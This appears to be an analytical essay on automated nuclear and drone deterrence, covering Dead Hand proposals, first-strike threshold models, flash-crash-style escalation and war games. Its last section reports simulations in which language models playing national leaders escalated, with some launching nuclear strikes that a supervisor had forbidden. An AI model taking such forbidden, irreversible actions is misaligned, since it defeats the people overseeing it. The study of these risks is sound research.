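In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, propose that the United States might need an automatic response system because a president has less and less time to decide. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15, and they cite an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. They fear that a president could be dead, or cut off from his forces, before giving an order.

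Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks. Software would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces. Their article *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, written for War on the Rocks five years later, gives more detail. In manual mode, the system would show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would detect incoming weapons and authorise the response itself.

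The automatic mode would therefore act on a warning, whereas Perimeter waited for an explosion. Lowther and McGiffin would reduce the danger by requiring several differently designed algorithms to agree, and by calling in a person if they disagreed. The United States already checks infrared satellites against radar. But different algorithms can make the same mistake if they learned from similar data. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that developers would have to train the algorithms on simulations, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

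Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's centre for AI, called himself as strong a supporter of military AI as anyone could find. But when asked whether America needed a dead hand, he said, "No. We do not." CSIS published a reply that accepted that the proposal for a dead hand might be right about the problem but called its solution wrong.

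In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) also disputed the diagnosis. Russia's Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower on a long flight, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports but not a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could reach Washington with little warning, but that has been true for decades. O'Brien thinks Russia built its new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences.

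O'Brien also doubts that software could cope with the data from a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, though they conceded that nobody can practise nuclear war repeatedly as the program practised Go. O'Brien adds that a Go player can always see where every piece is, whereas an enemy in a war first feeds the sensors false data and then starts destroying them. If the system ignored every gap in its data, it would not solve the problem of speed, but treating gaps as signs of attack would be very dangerous.

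Speed also matters less for retaliation than for defence. A ship's gun has only seconds to stop a missile before it hits the ship. A nuclear response can come hours after the attack if the weapons survive, and O'Brien notes that the United States always has missile submarines at sea. Lowther and McGiffin considered relying on such a second strike, with land-based missiles moved on to roads and railways. They objected that the country would have to accept many deaths in the first strike. But an automatic launch would not stop warheads already on their way, although it might destroy missiles the enemy had kept in reserve.

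An attack could still kill the leaders and leave the weapons without orders. To guard against this, O'Brien proposes mobile command posts, spare communications, and air-to-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. He also mentions Britain's letters of last resort, in which the prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. An officer could misuse that authority or refuse to fire. But if a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, an occasional refusal does little to weaken deterrence.

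The strongest part of the American proposal may be working through possible attacks in peacetime, which would help any president, with or without an automatic launch. Lowther and McGiffin say that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide, and that presidents do not take part in the exercises that rehearse the decision. Reiner and Wehsener similarly wanted the debate to move to where AI would help and at what risk. Using public sources, they identified 99 of the American nuclear command system's more than 200 parts and judged about 39 per cent of those 99 to be plausible candidates for deep learning. Their examples include signal processing and data links, which are far removed from the decision to launch.

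### Interception, retaliation and pre-emption

Automated deterrence takes three forms, and they affect a rival in different ways.

| Form | What sets it off | Why a rival might not attack | What a false activation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic interception | A missile or aircraft on its way | The attack will probably fail | Destroys whatever was approaching |
| Automatic retaliation | Evidence that an attack has begun or landed | The rival will suffer for it | May start a war |
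| Automatic pre-emption | Signs that an attack is coming | The rival may lose its weapons before it can use them | May start a war with a rival who had not decided to attack |

Interception deters an attacker by making an attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose a missile costs the attacker 1 and a hit is worth 5. If the defence stops nine missiles in ten, each missile gains 0.5 on average, which is less than it costs, so it is not worth firing. This involves no threat to the attacker's cities, and he is safe if he does not attack. He can also expect the defender to respond, because shooting down a missile is clearly in the defender's interest.

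Denial has limits. If the target is valuable enough, the attacker can send more missiles. With ten, there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one will get past the same defence. Interception can also look threatening when it protects a country that might strike first. O'Brien describes a persistent Russian fear that American precision weapons could destroy most of Russia's missiles and that missile defences would then stop the rest.

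A threat to pre-empt can make an attack more likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes from Schelling the point that deterrence requires a rival to believe both that it will suffer if it attacks and that it will be left alone if it does not. Automatic pre-emption weakens the second belief, because the machine may mistake an exercise for preparations for an attack.

The earlier condition can include this. Let q be the rival's estimate of the probability that the machine will strike even if the rival holds back, and suppose such a strike also costs it L. Holding back is now worth −q × L on average, so deterrence requires

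r > (G + q × L) / (G + L).

In the island example, with G = 1 and L = 3, deterring the rival required a chance of response above 25 per cent. If the rival sees a 40 per cent chance of being struck even if it doesn't attack, that threshold rises to 55 per cent. A rival that puts the chance of a response at 50 per cent was deterred before but now has reason to attack. If attacking first would also destroy some of the waiting weapons, the chance of a response, r, falls and the rival has more reason to attack.

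An automatic response also makes ordinary precautions dangerous. A government that fears an attack will want to protect its missile launchers by moving them out of their shelters. If an enemy machine treats that movement as a sign of attack, the government must either leave the launchers vulnerable in their shelters or risk setting off the machine.

The Soviet Union once had a program called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it was biased because its users fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, and this contributed to a nuclear scare in 1983. VRYAN controlled no weapons, but if it had been connected to a launcher, its biased estimates would have led to launch orders.

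Lowther and McGiffin listed pre-emption among the alternatives to their system, although in their version the president gives the order. They called the idea antithetical to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society, and suggested that it might keep an enemy away from American red lines. That could work if the enemy knew where the lines were and trusted the United States not to attack unless they were crossed. It is hard to see how an enemy could trust a machine to show that restraint if its warning signs were secret.

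Automatic retaliation is easier to trust because it requires evidence of an actual attack. A rival may still fear a false activation, so q is not zero. It is probably higher for a system that responds to warnings than for one that responds only after explosions.

### Must the enemy know, and will he believe it?

A secret system cannot deter anyone, which is the central joke of *Dr. Strangelove*, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Lowther and McGiffin say that the United States found out and then used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not target the Soviet leadership directly. That would be good evidence that such a system can deter, but most of the public testimony about Perimeter dates from 1992 or later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, as Yarynich said.

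In their later article, the president would switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy. The enemy might become more cautious or take the announcement as preparation for war. In August 2025, after former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand online, President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to new positions.

The attacker also has to believe the announcement that the response is automatic. In a game of chicken, a driver can see the other driver throw the steering wheel out of the window, but nobody can see from outside whether a computer controls a missile or whether its owners have kept a hidden off switch. A sensible government would want an off switch, so its rival will suspect that there is one. Letting the rival inspect the software would settle the question but would also show it how to disable or deceive the system.

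This gives governments a reason to bluff. In the island example, suppose the attacker thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the automatic system is real. He puts the chance of a response at 90 per cent if it is real and 15 per cent if it isn't. His overall estimate of the chance of a response is then also 60 per cent, far above the 25 per cent threshold. A bluff he only partly believed would therefore deter him, without any risk of false activation. But the government would have to keep the secret for years, and its rival might respond to the imaginary system by building a real one.

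A state can also use automation to make a commitment more believable without firing at anyone. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) suggests algorithms that assess how strongly a state is willing to fight and then carry out a costly action to show it. They might issue a warning that sets off expensive preparations, or use up ammunition without causing casualties. A mistake would waste money and perhaps alarm neighbouring states, but it would be much easier to put right than a mistaken missile strike.

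### Whom would the machine hit?

Automatic retaliation deters only states that expect to be its target. Perimeter's sensors could detect an explosion but not who had caused it, and its designers had one enemy in mind. A country with several nuclear rivals cannot assume it knows which one attacked. If its system were programmed to retaliate against the most likely enemy, a third state could attack secretly and leave two of its rivals to destroy each other.

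Some of the weapons that Lowther and McGiffin cite as reasons for a faster response make this problem worse. They describe a Russian cruise missile launcher that looks like a shipping container and could fire from a cargo ship, a train or a lorry. An attack from one would leave little time to react and little evidence of who fired. Investigators might need days to identify the attacker, and a country whose second-strike force would survive the attack could wait for their findings before retaliating.

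### Why leaders may refuse

A leader who has committed to an automatic response cannot change it when the attack turns out to be different from the one he planned for. Suppose a single missile lands in an empty region, and the enemy's government calls to explain that a rogue commander fired it. A president might accept the explanation and demand compensation, but an automatic response would already be on its way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives Perimeter as an example of a commitment that, once triggered, would leave little chance to override it or calm the crisis.

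Horowitz expects leaders to resist automatic response systems because they want to control any escalation themselves. Official policy also favors human control, and several nuclear powers have publicly pledged to keep people in charge of launch decisions. Lowther and McGiffin concede that a president might not agree even to choose responses in advance.

Six years after his short answer, Shanahan (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. He warned that the mere perception that a state was doing so could be destabilising. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to add AI tools to their nuclear command systems to process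 information faster. Such tools do not launch weapons, but a rival may find it hard to tell from outside whether the AI only gives advice.

States that doubt their weapons or leaders would survive a first strike will probably be the most tempted to automate, as Horowitz also thinks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Those states may also have fewer satellites and radars to check a warning, so their risk of false activation could be higher than their rivals'.

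## How could automated forces start or widen a war?

Two governments can end up in a war that neither wants because each fears that the other is about to strike first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen even to governments that think clearly. In the book version of the argument, Schelling (1980) imagines an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, and so either may fire in what he regards as self-defence.

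### How sure must a government be before it strikes first?

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, reduced this decision to a single number. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called it the critical risk: the likelihood of an enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting. Let q be the chance that the enemy attacks, C_first the cost of striking first, and C_second the cost of being struck first. If peace costs nothing, waiting costs q × C_second on average, while striking costs C_first whatever the enemy was planning. Striking first is the cheaper choice when

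q > C_first / C_second.

The table uses invented costs to show how new weapons can move this threshold.

| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| The government's own automated weapons make its first strike more effective | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| The rival's automated weapons make a surprise attack more damaging | 40 | 160 | 25% |
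| The rival hides its missiles, so that most would survive a first strike | 90 | 100 | 90% |

At first, the government strikes if it thinks an attack is more than 40 per cent likely. If it then buys a swarm of drones that could destroy many enemy missiles before launch, its expected losses from striking first might halve. It would then strike if it thought an attack was more than 20 per cent likely, even though the enemy had done nothing new.

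The swarm gives the enemy more reason to fear an attack. Suppose country A has bought the swarm and country B has not. B doesn't know how likely A thinks an attack by B is, so it treats every figure from 0 to 50 per cent as equally probable. When A's threshold for striking first was 40 per cent, a fifth of that range lay above it, so B put the chance of an attack by A at 20 per cent. With A's threshold at 20 per cent, three-fifths of the range lies above it, and B's estimate rises to 60 per cent. That exceeds B's own threshold, which is still 40 per cent, so striking first is now B's better option. If A follows the same reasoning, it will expect B to attack and have a reason to strike first.

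The model leaves out much of what holds governments back, such as law, allies and the hope that a crisis will pass, but a larger penalty for striking first can represent these restraints. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 suggests that the incentive to strike first is real. Israel feared an Egyptian attack, and its air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground in one morning. Historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack. That war involved no automated forces, so the claim that automation would further lower the threshold for a first strike is an inference.

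Weapons that are powerful but exposed are especially dangerous in this model. Ellsberg's example was a plan to base American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed them, so they would have added little to American retaliation. But they could have done great damage if the United States fired first, so Soviet leaders would have had more to lose by waiting. Attack drones parked in the open near a border would create the same danger. Ellsberg preferred missiles that could survive an attack, such as those on submarines, because they make a rival's first strike less attractive without adding much to the owner's own.

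### Does the fear feed on itself?

Schelling asked whether "he thinks we think he'll attack" could turn a small risk into a large one. He found that it could not do so gradually between two calculating players who know the basic facts. Suppose each side has a 25 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, such as malice or a mistake, and both sides know this. If each would strike in self-defence only when the chance of being attacked exceeded 40 per cent, neither has a reason to do so. Each knows this about the other, so the expected chance of attack stays at 25 per cent. If one side's threshold falls to 20 per cent, that side strikes, its rival foresees this and strikes too, and war is certain.

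The fear does grow step by step if each side responds to danger by becoming more likely to fire. Nervous people do this, and Schelling's mechanical equivalent is a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber, or the reverse. A government that grows more afraid will set the system to raise an alarm on less evidence. It will then miss fewer bombers but have more false alarms, any of which might lead it to attack. This puts its rival in greater danger, so the rival adjusts its own system the same way.

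Suppose each side starts with a 10 per cent chance of attacking during a crisis, and each percentage point of danger from its rival leads it to accept another 0.6 points of risk that it will attack by mistake. The first round of adjustment adds 6 points, the second 3.6 and the third about 2.2, and the risk eventually settles at 25 per cent. If each point of danger adds 0.8 points, the risk settles at 50 per cent. If it adds a full point, the risk keeps rising until one side attacks. Software that tightened or loosened its own criteria for attacking as the enemy's forces moved could go through these rounds before either government noticed.

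Schelling showed that two similar rivals could both be better off if neither had a system that could attack on a false alarm, provided they value peace more than winning by surprise. But neither could easily check that the other had kept an agreement to go without such systems. The danger depends on how much evidence a side would require before attacking, which an inspector could not learn by examining its radar.

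### Two systems that react faster than people

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a crisis in which two countries have deployed swarms of armed drones close to each other. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of attack, because a delay could mean losing the swarm. The software might mistake sunlight glinting on metal for a rocket flame, or a faulty drone's swerve for an attack. If one swarm then fires and the other fires back, the fighting could spread before an officer has understood the first alert. Neither side can properly test how the two swarms would interact, because it doesn't have the other's software.

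Their best-known comparison is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American regulators later traced much of it to a fund's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The main American share index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. An automatic five-second pause at the Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall.

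Altmann and Sauer also cite a biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in 2011. One seller's program kept setting its price slightly below a competitor's, while the competitor's program kept setting its price about 27 per cent above the first seller's. Either rule would have been harmless against a fixed price, but together they raised the price by about 27 per cent each round until one seller intervened.

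Armed forces could write a similar pair of rules by accident. Suppose one side's software answers each attack with roughly equal force, while the other's adds 27 per cent to show resolve. After ten rounds, the attacks are about eleven times as heavy. At two seconds a round, this takes 20 seconds.

Runaway fighting between autonomous weapons could be harder to stop than a market crash. Stock exchanges can halt trading and cancel absurd trades, as they did in 2010, but no authority can halt the weapons of two hostile states or undo a death. However, drones run out of ammunition, and a local exchange of fire does not become a national war unless larger forces join in. If people still have to order those forces to act, the fighting may end once two swarms are destroyed. Altmann and Sauer add that this danger arises only when both sides have such weapons. Their claim about war is a prediction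 based on runaway interactions in commerce.

In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet missile attack because someone had fed a training tape into the system. Officers had time to check the satellites and radars, found nothing, and called off the alert. Altmann and Sauer fear that armies competing for speed will give up that time because a slower force would lose the first exchange.

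### Restraint that the other side can see

People can also delay a response to show that they want a conflict to stop. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. The Americans had planned to destroy the missile site if a plane was shot down, but President Kennedy chose to wait. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow. An automatic response based on the American plan would have struck the site, probably killing Soviet soldiers, while the two governments were close to a settlement.

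Holding fire signals restraint only if the rival believes someone chose to do it. When Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk surveillance drone in June 2019, an Iranian commander said his forces had deliberately spared a crewed American aircraft nearby. President Trump called the decision wise. If an automatic battery had not fired on the second aircraft, the Americans could not have told whether Iran was being careful or the plane had failed to match the battery's criteria.

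Communication can also fail when a government wants to stop fighting but cannot reach its weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys names this problem of dispersed command for the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty. Drones that search for targets without a radio link could similarly keep attacking after a ceasefire. Even with short flight times, a swarm launched a minute before the ceasefire would still carry out its attack.

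A government with automated forces could show restraint in other ways, such as pulling its drones back from a border or giving them visibly short ranges. It loses the chance to show restraint mainly when its systems are authorized to respond before anyone can choose not to.

### Was it an order or a fault?

After an attack, the victim has to decide whether it was deliberate. An essay published by The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that automation makes this harder because outsiders can't easily tell whether a software error or an order caused the attack. Its main example is the Iranian airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Iranian leaders treated the shootdown as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America.

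The shootdown is good evidence that a victim can take an error for a deliberate act, but poor evidence that a machine caused escalation. The Forge blames the ship's automated system for misidentifying the plane, but the Navy's inquiry found that the crew had misread correct data. Iran also accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq about two weeks later. Some historians think the shootdown contributed to that decision, because Iranian leaders took it as a sign that the United States was entering the war against them.

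States have also accepted deadly attacks as mistakes. Iraq apologised for its 1987 attack on the USS Stark, and the United States, which was then leaning towards Iraq, did not retaliate. Blaming a software fault could similarly help two governments avoid escalation without either having to back down in public. But a government that attacked on purpose could use the same excuse. If one state does this, its rivals will be less willing to believe the next honest explanation.

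### Does force become easier to use?

Governments may attack more readily when they risk fewer of their own people. Small drones are also becoming cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm that arrives from many directions is hard to stop. Altmann and Sauer don't think any one of these changes would transform military decisions, but they expect the combination to reward whoever attacks first.

The Forge calls the reduced personal risk a moral hazard, meaning that people take more chances when they don't bear the consequences. It applies this to the defender as well. In March 2023, Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit its propeller. The Forge suggests that Russian commanders accepted the risk because no American was on board. That is plausible, but it infers their motives, and Russian pilots have also flown dangerously close to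 crewed aircraft.

Armed drones have made some operations easier. The United States has used them for years to kill people in countries where it would have hesitated to send troops or pilots. Those drones were flown by people far away, so the reduction in risk to personnel came mostly from remote control. Autonomy also lets an army launch more machines than it has pilots and keep attacking when its communications are jammed. The claim that governments will start more wars as a result is still a forecast.

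### Pressure on nuclear forces

A conventional war could become nuclear if automated weapons seemed able to destroy one side's nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the 2026 article by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, describes how this might happen on land and at sea. Drones could follow the lorries that carry mobile missiles. Seabed sensors could detect submarines passing through narrow waters, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Altmann and Sauer point out that a swarm could disable a missile without destroying it, by attacking antennas, sensors or air intakes.

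Even a doubtful threat of this kind puts pressure on leaders. A government that expects to lose its missiles may launch them on warning, before the first explosion. Early in a war, it may also give field commanders the authority to launch, for fear that an attack will kill its leaders or cut their communications. More people can then start a nuclear war, and each of them sees only part of the situation. A rival that notices the change has another reason to strike quickly.

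Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt the threat. A mobile launcher that has been found will have moved by the time a weapon arrives, so an attacker would have to follow nearly all the launchers at once across a large country while the enemy hid them and set out decoys. Underwater drones have small batteries and can't easily send messages through water, and watching even a known passage would take a very large number of sensors.

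Attacks on nuclear-capable forces have already happened without nuclear escalation. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia in lorries and damaged or destroyed bombers at several air bases, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia continued its conventional war, but its submarines and land-based missiles were untouched, so the attack does not show what a government would do if it feared losing nearly all its nuclear forces. American presidents delegated some nuclear authority during the Cold War, but the idea that autonomous weapons could pressure leaders into delegating it is an extrapolation from that history.

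### Small risks over many encounters

A tiny risk becomes substantial if a military takes it often enough. Suppose the armed patrol drones of two rivals meet about 14 times a day along a disputed border, or 5,000 times a year. In each encounter there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a machine wrongly opens fire. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful firing in the year is

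1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000,

or about 39 per cent. To keep it below 1 per cent, the risk per encounter would have to be about 1 in 500,000. Engineers would need roughly 1.5 million encounters without a wrongful firing to demonstrate that with the usual 95 per cent confidence.

The encounters may not be independent. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the software has a hidden fault, which would cause wrongful fire in one in 500 encounters. The average risk per encounter is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least one wrongful firing in the year falls to about 5 per cent. If the fault exists, however, the two sides should expect about ten wrongful firings in that year. A rival might forgive the first as an accident, but by the fourth or fifth it would probably suspect that they were deliberate.

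Wrongful fire does not always lead to war. If one such incident in 50 did, the annual risk of war from the independent faults would be about 1 per cent. The share of incidents leading to war would be higher in a crisis, when the victim already expects an attack. Human patrols also make mistakes, so a comparison with machines depends on both the error rate per encounter and the number of encounters. Machines that were half as likely as soldiers to fire wrongly in each encounter, but met the enemy three times as often, would fire wrongly 50 per cent more often overall.

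Governments sometimes practise brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a shared risk of war that neither side fully controls. To explain it, Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel that spins once a day and has a small chance each time of starting a total war. Its owner tells the enemy that the box will keep running until the enemy gives way. If the daily chance is 1 per cent, the chance of war within 30 days is about 26 per cent. Armed autonomous patrols in disputed waters could work in much the same way, even if the government that sent them would never order a war.

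### Why armed forces may be careful

Horowitz thinks many of these warnings assume armed forces will act against their own interests. "Most important, militaries want their systems to work", he writes. No commander wants a weapon that attacks the wrong target or starts an unwanted battle, and leaders want to control escalation themselves. Modern armed forces also test their equipment, and the difficulty of testing AI is already slowing its adoption in the United States.

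Automation might reduce the danger in some cases. Software that recognises a missile launch sooner gives leaders more time to think, and may reveal that a warning is false. An armed force that distrusts good software could therefore miss a chance to avoid an accident. Horowitz compares this distrust to that of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to better ones already available.

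He expects the danger to be greatest soon after a system enters service, when users may trust it too much. After some accidents they may trust it too little, but with experience their trust should eventually match what the system can do.

Horowitz argues that a nuclear-armed state's willingness to automate its response depends most on its second-strike capability. A government confident that its submarines would survive an attack gains little from a faster automatic response, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first hour may accept the new risk of error. He suggests that North Korea, and possibly Pakistan, might be tempted. Authoritarian rulers may also favor automation because it reduces their reliance on people who might refuse orders out of disloyalty.

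This argument is persuasive for nuclear launch, where one error could destroy the country that made it, but less so for two drone swarms at a border. A military can test its own drones thoroughly and still not know how they will interact with an enemy's secret software. Even if each system worked exactly as its owner intended, the two could still escalate, as the two booksellers' programs did.

Competition may also make states less cautious. In 2016 the American deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said the United States would delegate lethal decisions only where events move faster than human reactions. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to settle which side is right about nuclear risk.

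### What happens when someone shoots down a drone

Encouragingly, states have often shot down each other's drones without going to war. After Iran destroyed the Global Hawk in 2019, Trump approved a retaliatory strike but cancelled it shortly before it was due, saying it would have killed about 150 people, which was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian military systems instead. After the collision over the Black Sea in 2023, it protested and kept flying drones in the region. Later that year an American fighter shot down an armed Turkish drone in Syria, and the two countries remained allies.

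The Forge treats some of these cases as escalation, because the absence of a crew may have encouraged the attack. Its strongest example is from February 2018, when an Iranian drone entered Israel from Syria. Israel shot it down and bombed the base that had controlled it. Syrian missiles then brought down one of the attacking F-16s, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and Iranian positions near Damascus. Russia intervened to calm the situation, and the fighting stopped within a day.

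That sequence supports both views. The dangerous exchange began with a drone, and Iran would probably not have risked it with a piloted aircraft. But Israel's heaviest attack came after it lost a crewed aircraft, and the exchange still ended short of war. Lin-Greenberg, whose research The Forge summarises, also found in experiments that officers retaliate less strongly for a lost drone than for a lost crew.

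Suppose that one shootdown in 50 leads to war when the aircraft has a crew, and one in 500 when it doesn't. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones then reduces the risk of war as long as it leads to fewer than ten times as many shootdowns. Nobody knows the real figures, and even the loss of a crewed aircraft rarely leads to war. When Turkey shot down a Russian bomber in 2015, one of the crew died, yet Russia responded mainly with economic sanctions. So if a drone shootdown doesn't lead to war, that is only modest evidence that the lack of a crew was the reason.

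These cases also provide little evidence about automatic retaliation, because people operated most of the drones remotely and in each case people decided how to respond to the loss. Trump could cancel the strike on Iran because the aircraft were waiting for his order.

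## What have war games and simulations found?

Real crises offer almost no evidence about automatic retaliation, so researchers have turned to war games. Players act as commanders or leaders in an invented conflict, and rules or umpires determine the results of their choices. Some games put people in charge of automated forces. Many recent games have no human players. Instead, the leaders are played by language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT.

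### People in command of automated forces

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study based on a war game. The game was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and all sides had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation that was just as fast.

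Wong says the machines in the game escalated in ways that people had not expected and could not manage. The fighting killed people, and the first deaths made the players much more heated. Her team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring.

Players also changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. A side that lets its ships fire without human approval gives up the choice of whether to fire, so the setting that signals resolve can also start a fight. RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that an attack on crewed forces would kill people and make a strong response more probable.

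A single game can reveal a chain of events that its players did not foresee, but one game isn't enough to estimate how likely that chain is. The weapons were also imaginary, so the designers had to decide how they would behave. If the designers assumed that the machines would be fast and inflexible, some of the escalation came from that assumption.

In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND team (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game so that army companies could fight with remotely operated or fully autonomous vehicles. This smaller-scale game is much closer to the actual use of autonomous weapons than a game about presidents. But the researchers had to write the vehicles' combat statistics into the rules, so they could use the game to explore tactics but not to find out how often a real vehicle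 would attack the wrong target.

### Language models as leaders

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran an early test without human players. Eight countries, each with its own history and aims, went through a crisis lasting 14 simulated days. One language model played all eight leaders, who chose each day from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear strikes. A model also described how those actions changed the world. Each simulation began either in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, and ran each simulation ten times.

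Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for a nuclear strike. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that escalation rose at first with every model and that none brought it down over the course of a game. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that violent or nuclear acts were rare outliers. Those outliers have a large effect on an average score, because it takes 30 peace initiatives to offset one nuclear strike.

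GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was also the only model that had not been trained with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers reward the model for giving the kind people prefer. An army would be unlikely to buy such an unfinished model, so its results are a poor guide to real use.

The problem persisted in newer models. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 of them, including some that reason at length before answering. The extra reasoning did not reduce the risk, and some simulations ended in nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

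### The same crisis for experts and models

We can only call a model too aggressive if we know what people would do in its place. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis scenario to more than 200 national-security experts and to language models. In the scenario, an American force with a new AI weapon faced Chinese vessels in the Taiwan Strait. The weapon could fire automatically or only help with targeting. The teams decided how to use it and whether to hold fire unless fired upon. The researchers varied what they told the teams about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training.

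In the second round, the teams learned that the president had chosen automatic fire and that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. They then recommended a response, with options ranging from preserving the status quo to invasion. The scenario is unusually close to the accident that worries critics of autonomous weapons, although people or simulated people chose the response.

According to Payne's summary of the result in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Lamparth's team, a little more cautiously, reported that people and models broadly agreed but differed on particular choices. Those differences depended on the model and on whether it first wrote out a discussion between the players. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no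 clear difference. If a model plays both characters alike, a government can't learn much from it about how a particular rival would react.

The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) found the opposite: its AI team was more cautious than its human team. The humans chose not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast. But they escorted ships through China's blockade and told China that they considered its attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down against the human team but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI team.

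Two outcomes are far too few to show that caution caused the invasion, but they do show a weakness in scoring games by aggressive moves. The AI team would have scored as the safer one, even though its game ended in a larger war.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, set three more recent models against each other: GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. Alpha had 1,944 warheads and better technology, while Beta had 347 warheads and a much larger army.

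Each turn had four steps:

1. Each model wrote an assessment of the crisis, its rival and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. The simulation revealed both actions together and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. The other 21 ran from diplomatic protests through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. A side won outright when its lead in territory reached five points.

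Each nuclear-level action also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that moved it one to three rungs higher, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. That figure mostly reflects the accident rate built into the rules, since 20 nuclear-level actions with a 10 per cent chance each have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one accident.

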